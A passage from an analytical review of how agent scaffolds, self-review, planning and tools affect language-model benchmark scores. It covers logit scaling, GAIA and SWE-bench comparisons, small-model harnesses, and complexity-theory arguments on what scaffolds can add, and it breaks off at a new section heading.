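A model that improves an answer on a second pass may not have corrected anything. It may have ignored the draft and solved the problem from scratch. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these possibilities by having one model write a draft and a different model review it. They measured accuracy in four conditions:

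- x₁: the first model answers alone
- x₂: the second model reviews the first model's draft
- x₃: the second model answers alone, without seeing a draft
- x₄: the second model gets the same review prompt as in x₂, but with an empty template in place of the draft

The total gain then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The three parts are, in order, the effects of solving the problem again with a different model, of the review prompt and template, and of the draft's content.

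On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3% alone. A Gemini Flash model scored 87.4% when it reviewed GPT-4o-mini's drafts, 89.9% without a draft, and 90.4% with an empty one, so the entire gain came from using a better model. In the other pair of models, Gemini Flash Lite scored 61.6% alone, and GPT-5-mini scored 79.3% when it reviewed Flash Lite's drafts and 76.3% alone. The content of the drafts had no statistically significant effect in this pair.

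Programming problems gave a different result. Compared with asking the reviewer to solve the problem directly, the review prompt with an empty code template raised accuracy by 25.9 points in one pair and 42.9 in the other. Ning and colleagues suggest that the template led the reviewer to produce a complete program that handled input and output correctly. If so, much of the apparent benefit of review came from help with the format of the answer. Drafts lowered the score compared with the empty template, and in the pair where Ning and colleagues examined difficulty, they did more harm on harder problems. A reviewer that starts from a flawed program may keep its structure and patch it when starting again would work better.

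The order of the models also mattered. When the stronger model wrote the draft and the weaker one reviewed it, the content of the draft usually helped.

In ordinary reflection, the same model writes and reviews. A second independent attempt by that model is on average as accurate as the first, so any real gain has to come from the review prompt or from something useful in the draft. The SAT results fit this, since a draft SAT answer gives the model something definite to check. But Stav and colleagues did not include an empty-draft condition, so they could not measure how much the review prompt contributed.

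### Feedback from tests and tools

A reliable test keeps reflection from breaking right answers, because the agent revises only the attempts that fail. A model that starts at 90% accuracy and repairs 30% of its errors then gains 3 pp. It would lose 1.5 pp overall if review also broke 5% of its right answers. Real tests are less reliable than this, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

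One of the three task-specific subagents in Hu and colleagues' experiment performed a test of this kind, running the original program and the new version on the same input and comparing the outputs. The three subagents together produced the largest gain of any component, but Hu and colleagues did not test them separately.

Detecting an error does not guarantee that a model can fix it. In *ReFlect* (2026), models with about 70 billion parameters attempted to repair their reasoning on 300 difficult problems. Repair succeeded in only 5% to 16% of cases, whether the feedback came from a written critique, fixed rules or running code. On problems too hard for the model, better feedback can prevent harm without producing much gain.

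*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided self-review with review based on lessons from earlier failures. An agent first worked through training tasks, found recurring mistakes, and built tools, instructions and automatic checks to prevent them. The researchers then tested four arrangements. One was a minimal scaffold, and another added these improvements directly to it. In the other two, a second copy of the same model reviewed every proposed step before it ran, either without guidance or with the lessons. The reviewer could not see the correct answers.

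The table shows the average success of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on spreadsheet editing, simulated apps and a chemistry task that asks for the ingredients needed to make a given molecule. It also shows the success of the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the chemistry task.

| Arrangement | Two stronger models | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold | 68.6% | 16% |
| Self-review without guidance | 69.2% | 12% |
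| Improvements built into the scaffold | 78.1% | 48% |
| Self-review with the lessons | 81.1% | 36% |

Self-review alone added 0.6 points for the stronger models, while review with the lessons added 12.5. Most of that gain came from the lessons, since building them into the scaffold added 9.5 points without a reviewer.

The weaker model's score fell from 16% to 12% when it reviewed itself. A drop of four tasks out of 100 in a single run could be chance, but the lessons also worked less well through a reviewer than as part of the scaffold, a difference of 12 tasks. With this model, the reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it examined, and Ye and colleagues judge that its changes did more harm than good.

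The spreadsheet tasks show how the lessons helped. Many of the spreadsheets include a few completed cells as examples, and agents often overwrite them by mistake. A reviewer given a lesson about this error can stop an agent from finishing and have it compare the original file with the edited one. The agent can then use the result to check its work instead of relying on the reviewer's opinion.

The same contrast appeared when Ye and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had reviewed, then had it work alone in the minimal scaffold. On the chemistry task, the small model scored 12% before training, 11% after training on runs reviewed without guidance, and 30% after training on runs reviewed with the lessons. It scored only 15% when the reviewer had seen the correct answers but not the lessons. Apparently the small model learned more from a procedure for checking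 its work than from corrections that depended on knowing the answer.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives similar evidence for a 9-billion-parameter agent. The agent performed about as well without its required checks, but worse without its stored lessons.

### Planning and reflection in four games

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) added reflection and planning to agents that played simple text games. Before each move, the agent reflected on what had happened so far. In one version, a planner also looked up to three moves ahead and chose the next move. The games were Bandit (finding which of two slot machines pays more), Rock Paper Scissors against a biased opponent, Tower of Hanoi with three disks, and Messenger (delivering a message while avoiding an enemy). The table shows the median score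 over three runs for the smallest and largest models.

| Game | 8B, base | 8B, reflection | 8B, reflection and planner | 70B, base | 70B, reflection | 70B, reflection and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 40.4 | 37.4 | 34.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| Rock Paper Scissors | 17.2 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Messenger | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.00 |

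Wong and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly help smaller models on the more complex games. The Tower of Hanoi results support this, because the small model improved and the large one got worse. The Rock Paper Scissors results don't, because only the large model improved. Each round of that game reveals the opponent's move, which gives the model real feedback to reflect on, but it has to be good enough to find the pattern. In Bandit, where a simple strategy works well, the extra text seems only to have distracted the small model.

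The planner's results are particularly uncertain. The large model scored between 34 and 48 in Bandit and between −1 (failure) and 1 (success) in Messenger. All the planner scores for these two models are whole numbers, which would be very unlikely for averages over 20 games, so each probably comes from a single game.

The reflection scores vary less from run to run. For DeepSeek-R1-14B, the one model among them with built-in reasoning, reflection lowered the median score in three of the four games (from 41.0 to 34.6 in Bandit, for example) and raised it slightly in Rock Paper Scissors.

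## Does the gain shrink as models improve?

Results from Wong and colleagues' games conflict on whether weaker or stronger models gain more from structure, as do results from larger experiments. If structure makes up for what a model lacks, its value should fall with each new model, and developers who maintain a scaffold can plan to remove it. The gain could even become a loss, as Freehand's results with stronger models suggest.

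### Why percentage points mislead

A gain in percentage points depends partly on the model's starting score. The table shows the gain at different starting scores if a scaffold always raises the score by one logit, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

| Score without the scaffold | Score with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 pp |
| 25% | 47.5% | 22.5 pp |
| 50% | 73% | 23 pp |
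| 75% | 89% | 14 pp |
| 90% | 96% | 6 pp |

If a family of models improved from 5% to 90%, the gain would triple and then fall back, although the scaffold's benefit never changed. A researcher who tested only the weaker half of the family would conclude that strong models benefit more, and one who tested only the stronger half would conclude the opposite. For a small shift, the gain is roughly

gain ≈ p × (1 − p) × shift in logits

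where p is the starting score. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%.

In some earlier comparisons, the models' gains are closer in logits than in percentage points. In Zhou and colleagues' GAIA results, the tool-use loop gained 26 pp for Gemini 3 Flash and 16 pp for Qwen3-30B, but both gains are close to 1.1 logits. In Qian and colleagues' theory-of-mind tests, the weaker model gained 2.4 times as much as the stronger one in percentage points, but only 1.5 times as much in logits.

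Logits are one of several reasonable scales, and which of two gains is larger can depend on the scale a researcher picks. But if a scaffold raises one model's score and lowers another's, it does so on every scale, so a reversal is better evidence than a gain that only shrinks.

Chance can also make the gain seem to shrink as models improve. If a model scores low through bad luck without the scaffold, it looks weaker than it is, and its gain looks larger because it is measured from that low score. This probably accounts for part of the correlation that Qian and colleagues found between gain and room for improvement, although their three repeats reduce the problem. Researchers can avoid it by measuring a model's strength on a separate test.

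### Ten models on three kinds of software work

Hu and colleagues did measure model strength separately, using an outside coding index to rank five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models within each family. They ran every model without built-in reasoning in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode.

On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead in the Qwen family narrowed from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest model, to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. The DeepSeek family showed no steady trend: OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 very little, helped the mid-range V3 and V3.1 more, and nearly tied with the other scaffold when both used V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't use a complex scaffold and a strong one doesn't need it.

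A constant benefit in logits doesn't explain this case, although it can also produce a gain that rises and then falls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 34% of the tasks, and at that level a constant benefit should produce nearly its largest gain in percentage points. OpenCode's lead was only 0.6 pp, so the benefit itself seems to have been small.

Chance is harder to rule out as the reason the lead narrowed from 6 to 2.67 pp. If reruns flip 13% of outcomes, as they did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, chance can move the difference between two scaffolds on 300 tasks by about 4 pp either way, and the change in that difference from one model to another by nearly 6 pp. The 3.33 pp drop is well within that range, though the lead did shrink gradually across the family.

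The public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shows a similar decline. OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 pp with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 pp with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The lead also fell by more than half in logits, from 0.57 to 0.25. But different teams submitted these results under different conditions.

The trend reversed on the two other benchmarks. On 70 tasks from ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a whole program, the weaker models did no better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. Only the latest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, benefited consistently. The result was similar on GitTaskBench, where an agent uses an existing code repository to complete 54 practical tasks. OpenCode began to help at Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and at DeepSeek-V3.1 in the DeepSeek family.

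These samples are small, and Hu and colleagues ran each combination once. Still, the same models in the same two scaffolds produced opposite trends on different tasks, which model strength alone can't explain. Hu and colleagues point out that repairs in SWE-bench Pro follow a fairly fixed workflow and usually touch only a few files. Developers may also have trained recent models on this kind of task, so the models may no longer need a scaffold to guide them.

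In the SWE-bench Pro runs, stronger Qwen models did more in each step when they used OpenCode, the larger scaffold. Every Qwen model took 36 to 38 steps per task, but the number of tool calls rose from 40 with Qwen3-Max to 72 with Qwen3.7-Max. The smaller scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, hardly allows several calls per step because it runs about one command at a time. DeepSeek-R1 made only 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, so it apparently stopped before it had explored much.

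### The 28-point gap on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace registered a prediction before collecting any data that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffold. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a tool-use loop, another was plan-then-execute, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough.

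The table shows the percentage of Level 2 attempts that succeeded, leaving out runs that a software defect ended.

| Model | Tool-use loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan-then-execute | Best minus worst | Difference between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
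| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, so Starace rejected the prediction. A regression in logits also found that the planning scaffolds helped Opus more than they helped most of the other models, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the result. But the experiment has three flaws that affect the 28-point figure.

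**The scaffolds had different tools.** The tool-use loop had a web browser but no search engine or text editor, while both planning scaffolds had web search and an editor. The loop averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt and the planning scaffolds 6 to 9, possibly because an agent may need several browser actions to find what one search returns. The 28-point difference therefore combines the effects of tools and structure.

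Starace acknowledges this and calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one, because they shared a tool set. That comparison supports the rejected prediction. Changing the structure changed Haiku's score by 26 points and Opus's by 1. On Level 1, Haiku's score changed by 25 points and no other model's changed by more than 3. Gemini's 11-point change on Level 2 doesn't fit a simple ranking by strength, but among the Claude models, the weakest was by far the most sensitive to structure.

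**A software defect ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the planning scaffolds.** Anthropic's service had begun to return an error code that its own software library could not read. For Opus on Level 2, the defect ended 96 of the 516 planning-scaffold runs. The gap is 28 points without those runs and 14 points if they count as failures. The defect occurred after a scaffold had deleted earlier web pages from a long conversation, so the lost runs probably involved harder questions than average. If so, leaving them out overstates the planning scaffolds' performance, and the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

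**Built-in reasoning was off.** The registered plan was to leave it on, but Starace turned it off to control costs. A separate planning call may have done work that the models would normally do in their built-in reasoning, so the gains from planning could be smaller with the models' usual settings.

### Five scaffolds on very small models

The largest gaps come from models small enough to run on a home computer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared their own scaffold, Mingbird, with four others on 18 tasks that required an agent to produce files. A program scored the files from 0 to 1 and ignored whatever the agent wrote about its work. The models had 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters.

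| Scaffold | 0.75 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Much of the difference came from runs that produced none of the requested files. This happened in 127 of the 357 usable runs, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as if the agent had finished. Mingbird produced none of the files in 4 of its 70 runs, compared with 50 of 72 for mini-SWE-agent.

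Wang and Huang built Mingbird around six automatic checks that a run must pass before the scaffold marks the work complete. These checks did not explain Mingbird's lead. Turning them off lowered the average score by 0.08 with the smallest model and 0.12 with the next smallest, and changed it by less than 0.01 with the two larger ones. All four differences could be due to chance.

A much simpler rule, which blocks a tool call that the model keeps repeating, seems to have mattered more. Without this rule in Mingbird, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41, and eight tasks that had produced at least one requested file produced none. No task changed in the other direction. The size of the drop is uncertain because rerunning a task unchanged moved this model's score by 0.37 on average, but chance would rarely produce a split of eight to zero (p = 0.008).

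The rule prevents failures like one in Pi's runs, where the smallest model kept trying to list a directory with a badly written path. It made 274 attempts, all but one of them identical, and each error message added to the context until it was full. On the same task, Mingbird disabled the repeated call and cleared part of the context. The model then wrote its file and scored 0.79.

Larger models got stuck this way less often, so Pi caught up. With the 4.7-billion-parameter model, Pi left no run empty and came within 0.08 of Mingbird. This looks like a clear case of compensation, where a scaffold prevents a specific failure and loses most of its advantage once the model stops failing that way.

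Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't show whether scaffolds matter less as models grow. On the tasks shared by all the scaffolds, Mingbird's lead over its best rival fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds rose from 0.65 to 0.78, because mini-SWE-agent stayed near the bottom while the others improved. Mini-SWE-agent scored low mainly because the Qwen models kept breaking its required reply format. With the largest model, Mingbird also had less room to extend its lead, since it and goose both scored a perfect 1.0 on eight tasks.

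Two other features of the experiment obscure the trend. The 3.7-billion-parameter model belongs to a different family from the other three, so a change at that point may be unrelated to size. Scores also varied widely between runs. With the smallest model, Mingbird averaged 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43 in three rounds of testing with the same settings.

### Strong models in generic scaffolds

Ramp tested 13 models, some of which scored almost 10 percentage points lower with a bash-only scaffold than with their developer's scaffold. micjm plotted each model's change against its score on a separate intelligence index and found that stronger models tended to lose less. The trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the index accounted for about 30% of the variation.

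The index is independent of Ramp's test, so an unlucky run could not have created this trend in the way described above. Using percentage points also causes little distortion here, because the six models that micjm lists scored between 43% and 73%, where percentage points and logits roughly agree. However, each model's loss also depends on how good its developer's scaffold is. The two strongest models are both from Anthropic and both use Claude Code, so their results can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of that scaffold.

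*SWE-Serve* (2026) also tested two strong models, with a similar result. Its benchmark has 53 tasks on the software that runs language models for users, and each model attempted every task three times per scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. Each scored lower in its developer's own scaffold, with Sol at 73.6% in Codex and Opus at 69.8% in Claude Code. Without weaker models for comparison, these results can't show whether the gain shrinks as models improve.

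*Harness-Bench* (2026) covers a wider range of ability and finds little sign that the gain shrinks as models improve. For nine of its models, the best and worst of seven scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The gap was 6.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average of the nine, and 7.4 for Gemma-4-31B, which had the lowest. A tenth model, from the Qwen family, had a gap of 39.2 points, which *Harness-Bench* investigates as a possible tool compatibility problem.

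Models of similar ability can also respond in opposite ways to the same scaffold. In *RIFT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild a room from a single photograph as a simulation that a robot could use, and were scored out of 100. Each model normally ran in its own developer's scaffold, but the researchers moved three of them to Claude Code for 30 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra rose from 39.7 to 43.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 22.6 to 27.9, while GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 20.2 to 18.0. The two weaker models had started within 3 points of each other. The changes are small, but GLM's score fell in all three simulators the study used.

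In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), GLM-5.3-Flash did much worse with extra tools. The benchmark gives an agent 20 requests in a row on the same codebase, each in a new conversation, and counts the chain as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. No scaffold completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. With richer tool sets, GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was up to 29 points lower, and the share of chains in which it broke a previously passing test rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%.

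Small differences in the success rate on each request become large over a chain of 20 requests. If each request succeeds independently with probability q, the agent completes the chain with probability q²⁰. A model that succeeds on 96.7% of requests would complete 51% of chains, and one that succeeds on 92.7% would complete 22%. So a scaffold that lowers the success rate on each request by 4 points could lower the completion rate for chains by 29 points. Real requests are not independent. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request fails about twice as often when it builds on broken code. But the calculation still shows why the loss looks so large.

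In mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51.1% of chains, almost the same as the full-size GLM-5.3 and well above Claude Opus 4.8 (39.2%), so it is not especially weak on this benchmark either. Its losses therefore suggest a poor match between this model and those scaffolds more than a rule that extra tools hurt weak models.

### How hard the task is for the model

Most of these results make sense if the gain depends on how hard a task is for a particular model. A scaffold can add little when the model already succeeds or when the task is too hard for the model to use the help. It can add most when the model sometimes succeeds and fails for reasons the scaffold addresses, such as stopping early or repeating an action. A model's general strength matters because it changes which tasks the model solves only some of the time.

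This reading reconciles the opposite trends in Hu and colleagues' results. Repairing a bug in SWE-bench Pro had become familiar work for the strongest models, so OpenCode helped them less. Rebuilding a program from scratch was still hard for them, and the weaker models could not manage a large scaffold and a large task at the same time.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* also shows that a model's strength alone is a poor guide to what will help it. Extra file tools tended to hinder the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3, but Mistral Medium 3.5 needed them on SWE-bench, even though it solved far more SWE-bench tasks than Nemotron-3 in the study's planning experiment. With only bash, 32.8% of Mistral's SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited a file, compared with 1.2% with the full set of tools. Mistral did better with bash alone on Terminal-Bench, where it did most of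 its work through bash even when it had other tools.

Anyone can explain a small gain afterwards by calling the task too easy or too hard, so testing this explanation requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the scores. GAIA's levels are one such measure. Excluding lost runs, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffold was 3 points on Level 1 and 28 on Level 2. If lost runs count as failures, the gap was about the same on both levels (13 and 14 points), but the order changed, with the tool-use loop first on Level 1 and last on Level 2. The scaffolds had different tools at both levels, so that flaw alone can't explain the change. For GPT-5.5, which handled Level 2 almost as well as Level 1, the gap grew only from 4 points to 6.

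Liu and Han's results give weaker support. OpenCode had a much larger lead on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but it had no such lead there with most of their other models.

If the gain depends on task difficulty, it should eventually fade on any fixed benchmark as models approach a perfect score, but the same scaffold may still help on harder tasks that those models can now attempt. A developer deciding whether to remove a component should therefore test the new model on the hardest tasks it will be used for, because the tasks that first justified the component may now be too easy to show a difference.

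## Can a scaffold solve tasks beyond the model's own ability?

Zhou and colleagues cite low scores on the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam and τ-bench as evidence that structure has no effect at a capability ceiling. But a model can score low for several reasons, and a scaffold can remove some of them.

### The two ceilings

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with direct prompting and with the best of the five structures for each model.

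| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, direct | Humanity's Last Exam, best structure | τ-bench, direct | τ-bench, best structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 26 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 25 | 7.8 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14 | 16 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14 | 12 | 0 | 3.9 |

GPT-5's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is three questions out of 50. If a rerun flips 13% of outcomes, as it did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, chance alone can move a difference on 50 questions by 10 percentage points either way. The sample is therefore too small to show whether structure helped.

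Gemini's rise from 14% to 25% with ReCode looks like a counterexample, but this gain and its gain on τ-bench are even less certain than GPT-5's. Gemini's scores of 25% here, 15% on τ-bench and 35% on SEAL are all multiples of 5%, so each could come from a run of only 20 tasks.

The ceiling on Humanity's Last Exam also seems too low. Google reports 33.7% for Gemini 3 Flash without tools, which is more than any structure achieved with any of the four models. Later models score higher still. Gemini 3.5 Flash reaches 40.2%, and Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reports 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of these models had a search engine or an interpreter, so the higher scores came from better models.

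The τ-bench scores may reflect the grading more than the model's ability. In the original benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer, uses a company's tools to look up and change records, and passes if the database ends up in the right state. Zhou and colleagues instead compared the model's sequence of actions with a reference sequence. Their scaffolds offered only web search and Python, which can't open a customer's booking. Under strict matching, a model that checks the refund policy before looking up the order could fail because the reference reverses those steps, even if the customer would get the same refund.

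GPT-5 can do this kind of work in a suitable setup. When OpenAI released the model in 2025, it reported a score of 96.7% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tasks are different, but a model with that score is unlikely to be capable of only 10% on customer service. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the telecom test as a legacy evaluation.

Some failures do seem to reflect a limit of the model's own ability. One question from Humanity's Last Exam concerns Khovanov homology, an algebraic tool for telling knots and links apart, and asks for the product of eight numbers. The correct answer is 2,490,840,000, but GPT-5 answered 362,880 with direct prompting and with each of the five structures. Each time, it assumed that the nth number was n + 1, which gives 2 × 3 × … × 9. The six attempts used about 295,000 tokens in total.

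Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to missing knowledge, since the tool-use loop made 15 tool calls without finding the computations it needed. Other causes are possible. The Python tool stopped every program after 30 seconds, which may have prevented a program from working out some of the eight numbers. GPT-5 also did not detect that its formula was wrong in any of the six attempts.

### Four limits

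A model may fail a task for any of these reasons:

- It lacks a fact that the answer depends on.
- The task takes more computation, step by step, than the model does in one call.
- The model can do every step, but it makes mistakes often enough to spoil a long sequence.
- It cannot recognise a right answer when it has one.

A scaffold can supply a fact the model lacks if one of its tools can find it, either by searching the web or, as in ARC-AGI-3, by acting in the environment. It can add computation by calling the model again or by running code. It can also reduce errors in unreliable steps by repeating and checking them. But if a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, more calls to the same model are unlikely to help much, as the experiments on self-correction suggest. The scaffold then needs a check from outside the model, such as a software test.

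Search can give a model information it lacks, but the model still has to choose between conflicting answers. On the question about the world's second-largest rice producer, GPT-5 made 10 tool calls with reflection, twice as many as with the tool-use loop. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found evidence that conflicted with its first answer, India, but kept that answer.

### Finding a path one road at a time

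Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) address the limit on computation in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They prove that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, a scaffold can solve a problem that the model inside it cannot solve in one short call.

The problem is to find out whether a path exists in a graph, which we can picture as a map of one-way roads. Suppose that roads run from A to B, from A to C, from B to D and from D to E, and we want to know whether a driver can get from A to E. In each call, the scaffold asks the model only whether one particular road exists. The scaffold remembers which towns it has reached and proceeds in rounds:

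1. It asks about roads from A to every other town, and finds B and C.
2. It asks about roads from B and C to towns it has not reached yet, and finds D.
3. It asks about roads from D, and finds E, so the answer is yes.

If a round finds no new town before the scaffold reaches its target, the answer is no. With N towns, this procedure needs at most N² calls and a little over 3N bits of memory. A map of 1,000 towns would take up to a million calls, but the scaffold would have to store only about 400 bytes.

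To compare this with a single call, Gai and colleagues use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Two of the classes they use describe circuits, networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers:

- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however large the input is. The number of gates can grow with the input, but only as fast as some fixed power of its size. Looking up one road is in AC⁰.
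- **TC⁰** also allows gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on, so these circuits can count. Language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can do anything that a transformer does to produce one token.
- **NL** contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with very little memory, enough to keep track of a few places in the input, if it can guess what to do next. The answer is yes if some series of guesses succeeds. Path-finding is in NL because the machine only has to remember the current town and guess the next road.

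Path-finding is also one of the hardest problems in NL, because an AC⁰ circuit can turn any other problem in NL into a question about paths. If TC⁰ circuits could solve path-finding on maps of every size, they could therefore solve everything in NL. The conjecture is that they cannot (NL ⊄ TC⁰). If it is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every path-finding problem in one pass, although such a transformer can solve them all inside the scaffold.

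### Why a longer chain of thought or a larger model helps

The proof also covers a model that writes a short chain of thought, whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. A map of 1,000 towns takes a million bits to store, one for each possible road, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. If the model had only two tokens to choose from, it could write about a million different chains of 20 tokens. A circuit can include a separate part for each chain and check them all at once, which adds only two layers. A model with such a short chain can therefore still solve only problems in TC⁰.

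A much longer chain has far too many possibilities for a circuit to check this way, so the argument no longer applies. The model can also do the search in writing. It runs through all its layers again for every new token and can reread the towns it has already listed, so the text replaces the scaffold's memory.

A larger model usually has more layers, so it can do more steps in sequence before it produces a token. Starting from single roads, each round of joining known paths end to end doubles the length covered, so ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 roads. A deep enough model could therefore handle any map up to a given size in one pass, but larger maps would need more layers.

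The theorem applies to models that answer almost immediately, so it does not show that a model with long built-in reasoning needs a scaffold for path-finding. GPT-5, for example, used about 5,000 tokens to answer the *Magda M.* question with direct prompting, which is much longer than a logarithmic chain. Such a model may still run out of context or make a mistake.

The model also contributes very little in this example. A short program could look up the roads and find the path without a model. This kind of scaffold is more useful when only a model can judge each step, for example when checking whether one line of an informal proof follows from the line before.

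The conjecture itself could be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, describes a proof OpenAI announced in October 2026 that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, another standard assumption about which problems are hard. That result does not bear directly on NL and TC⁰. A proof of NL ⊄ TC⁰ does not seem close. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

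### Training a model to replace its scaffold

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to work without its scaffold. They recorded the steps of a model working in a scaffold, which they call the teacher, and trained a second model, the student, to write out all those steps alone. This kind of training is called distillation.

One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, played here on a five-by-five grid. The model had only 680,000 parameters. Its scaffold kept a queue of board positions, always continued from the most promising one, and considered only the two moves the model rated most likely. The teacher solved 99% of ordinary test puzzles and 98% of a set whose solutions were mostly longer.

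A student of the same size stayed far below that. When it started from the trained model, it did about as well as that model did without a scaffold, and when it started from scratch, it did worse. In a similar experiment with a scaffold that could take back moves, training on twenty times as many examples made almost no difference.

As student size increased, the gap to the teacher that scored 99% shrank from 65 percentage points to 13, but no student closed it. With the scaffold that took back moves, the largest students outperformed their teacher, which solved only 76.5% of the ordinary puzzles.

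Gai and colleagues tested the effect of chain-of-thought length on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, with every result taken modulo 11. They trained small models to write out only the first L steps before answering. Without a scaffold, models trained with a small L did badly. Accuracy jumped between L = 18 and L = 19, and from L = 19 on, the models did as well alone as in the scaffold.

With the scaffold, accuracy was high no matter how few steps the model had learned. But this scaffold drew 16 candidates for each step and used a checker that had access to the correct result. Each result can have only 11 values, so 16 random guesses would include the correct one 78% of the time. The experiment shows that a longer chain can replace a scaffold, but much of the scaffold's accuracy may have come from the checker.

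The test on competition mathematics had no such checker. The scaffold sampled many independent solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, then used the same model to combine them in groups until one was left. Accuracy rose from about 31% with one call to 43.6% with 85 calls. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, and training more of its parameters added only 2.2 points. A student based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored higher than the teacher.

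Gai and colleagues take this as evidence that the student model must be larger to use the scaffold. They may be right, but larger models are usually already better at mathematics, so a larger student could score well with little help from the recorded steps. They also turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning. Leaving it on would have tested whether a longer chain of thought closes the gap on real mathematics, as it did in the arithmetic experiment.

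### Small errors in long tasks

Even the strongest models sometimes make mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions, arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four prompts in a family.

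A scaffold can help an agent finish long tasks that the model would almost never finish alone, even if the model gets no better at any single step. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, independently, completes 100 steps without an error only 5% of the time. If a scaffold catches every error and lets the agent retry that step once, the chance of failing a step drops from 3% to 0.09%, and the agent completes all 100 steps 91% of the time.

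A retry helps less if the model tends to repeat the same mistake, as it may when it misreads a picture. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning improved those answers much less than it did answers about text and symbols.

### Repeated attempts with a checker

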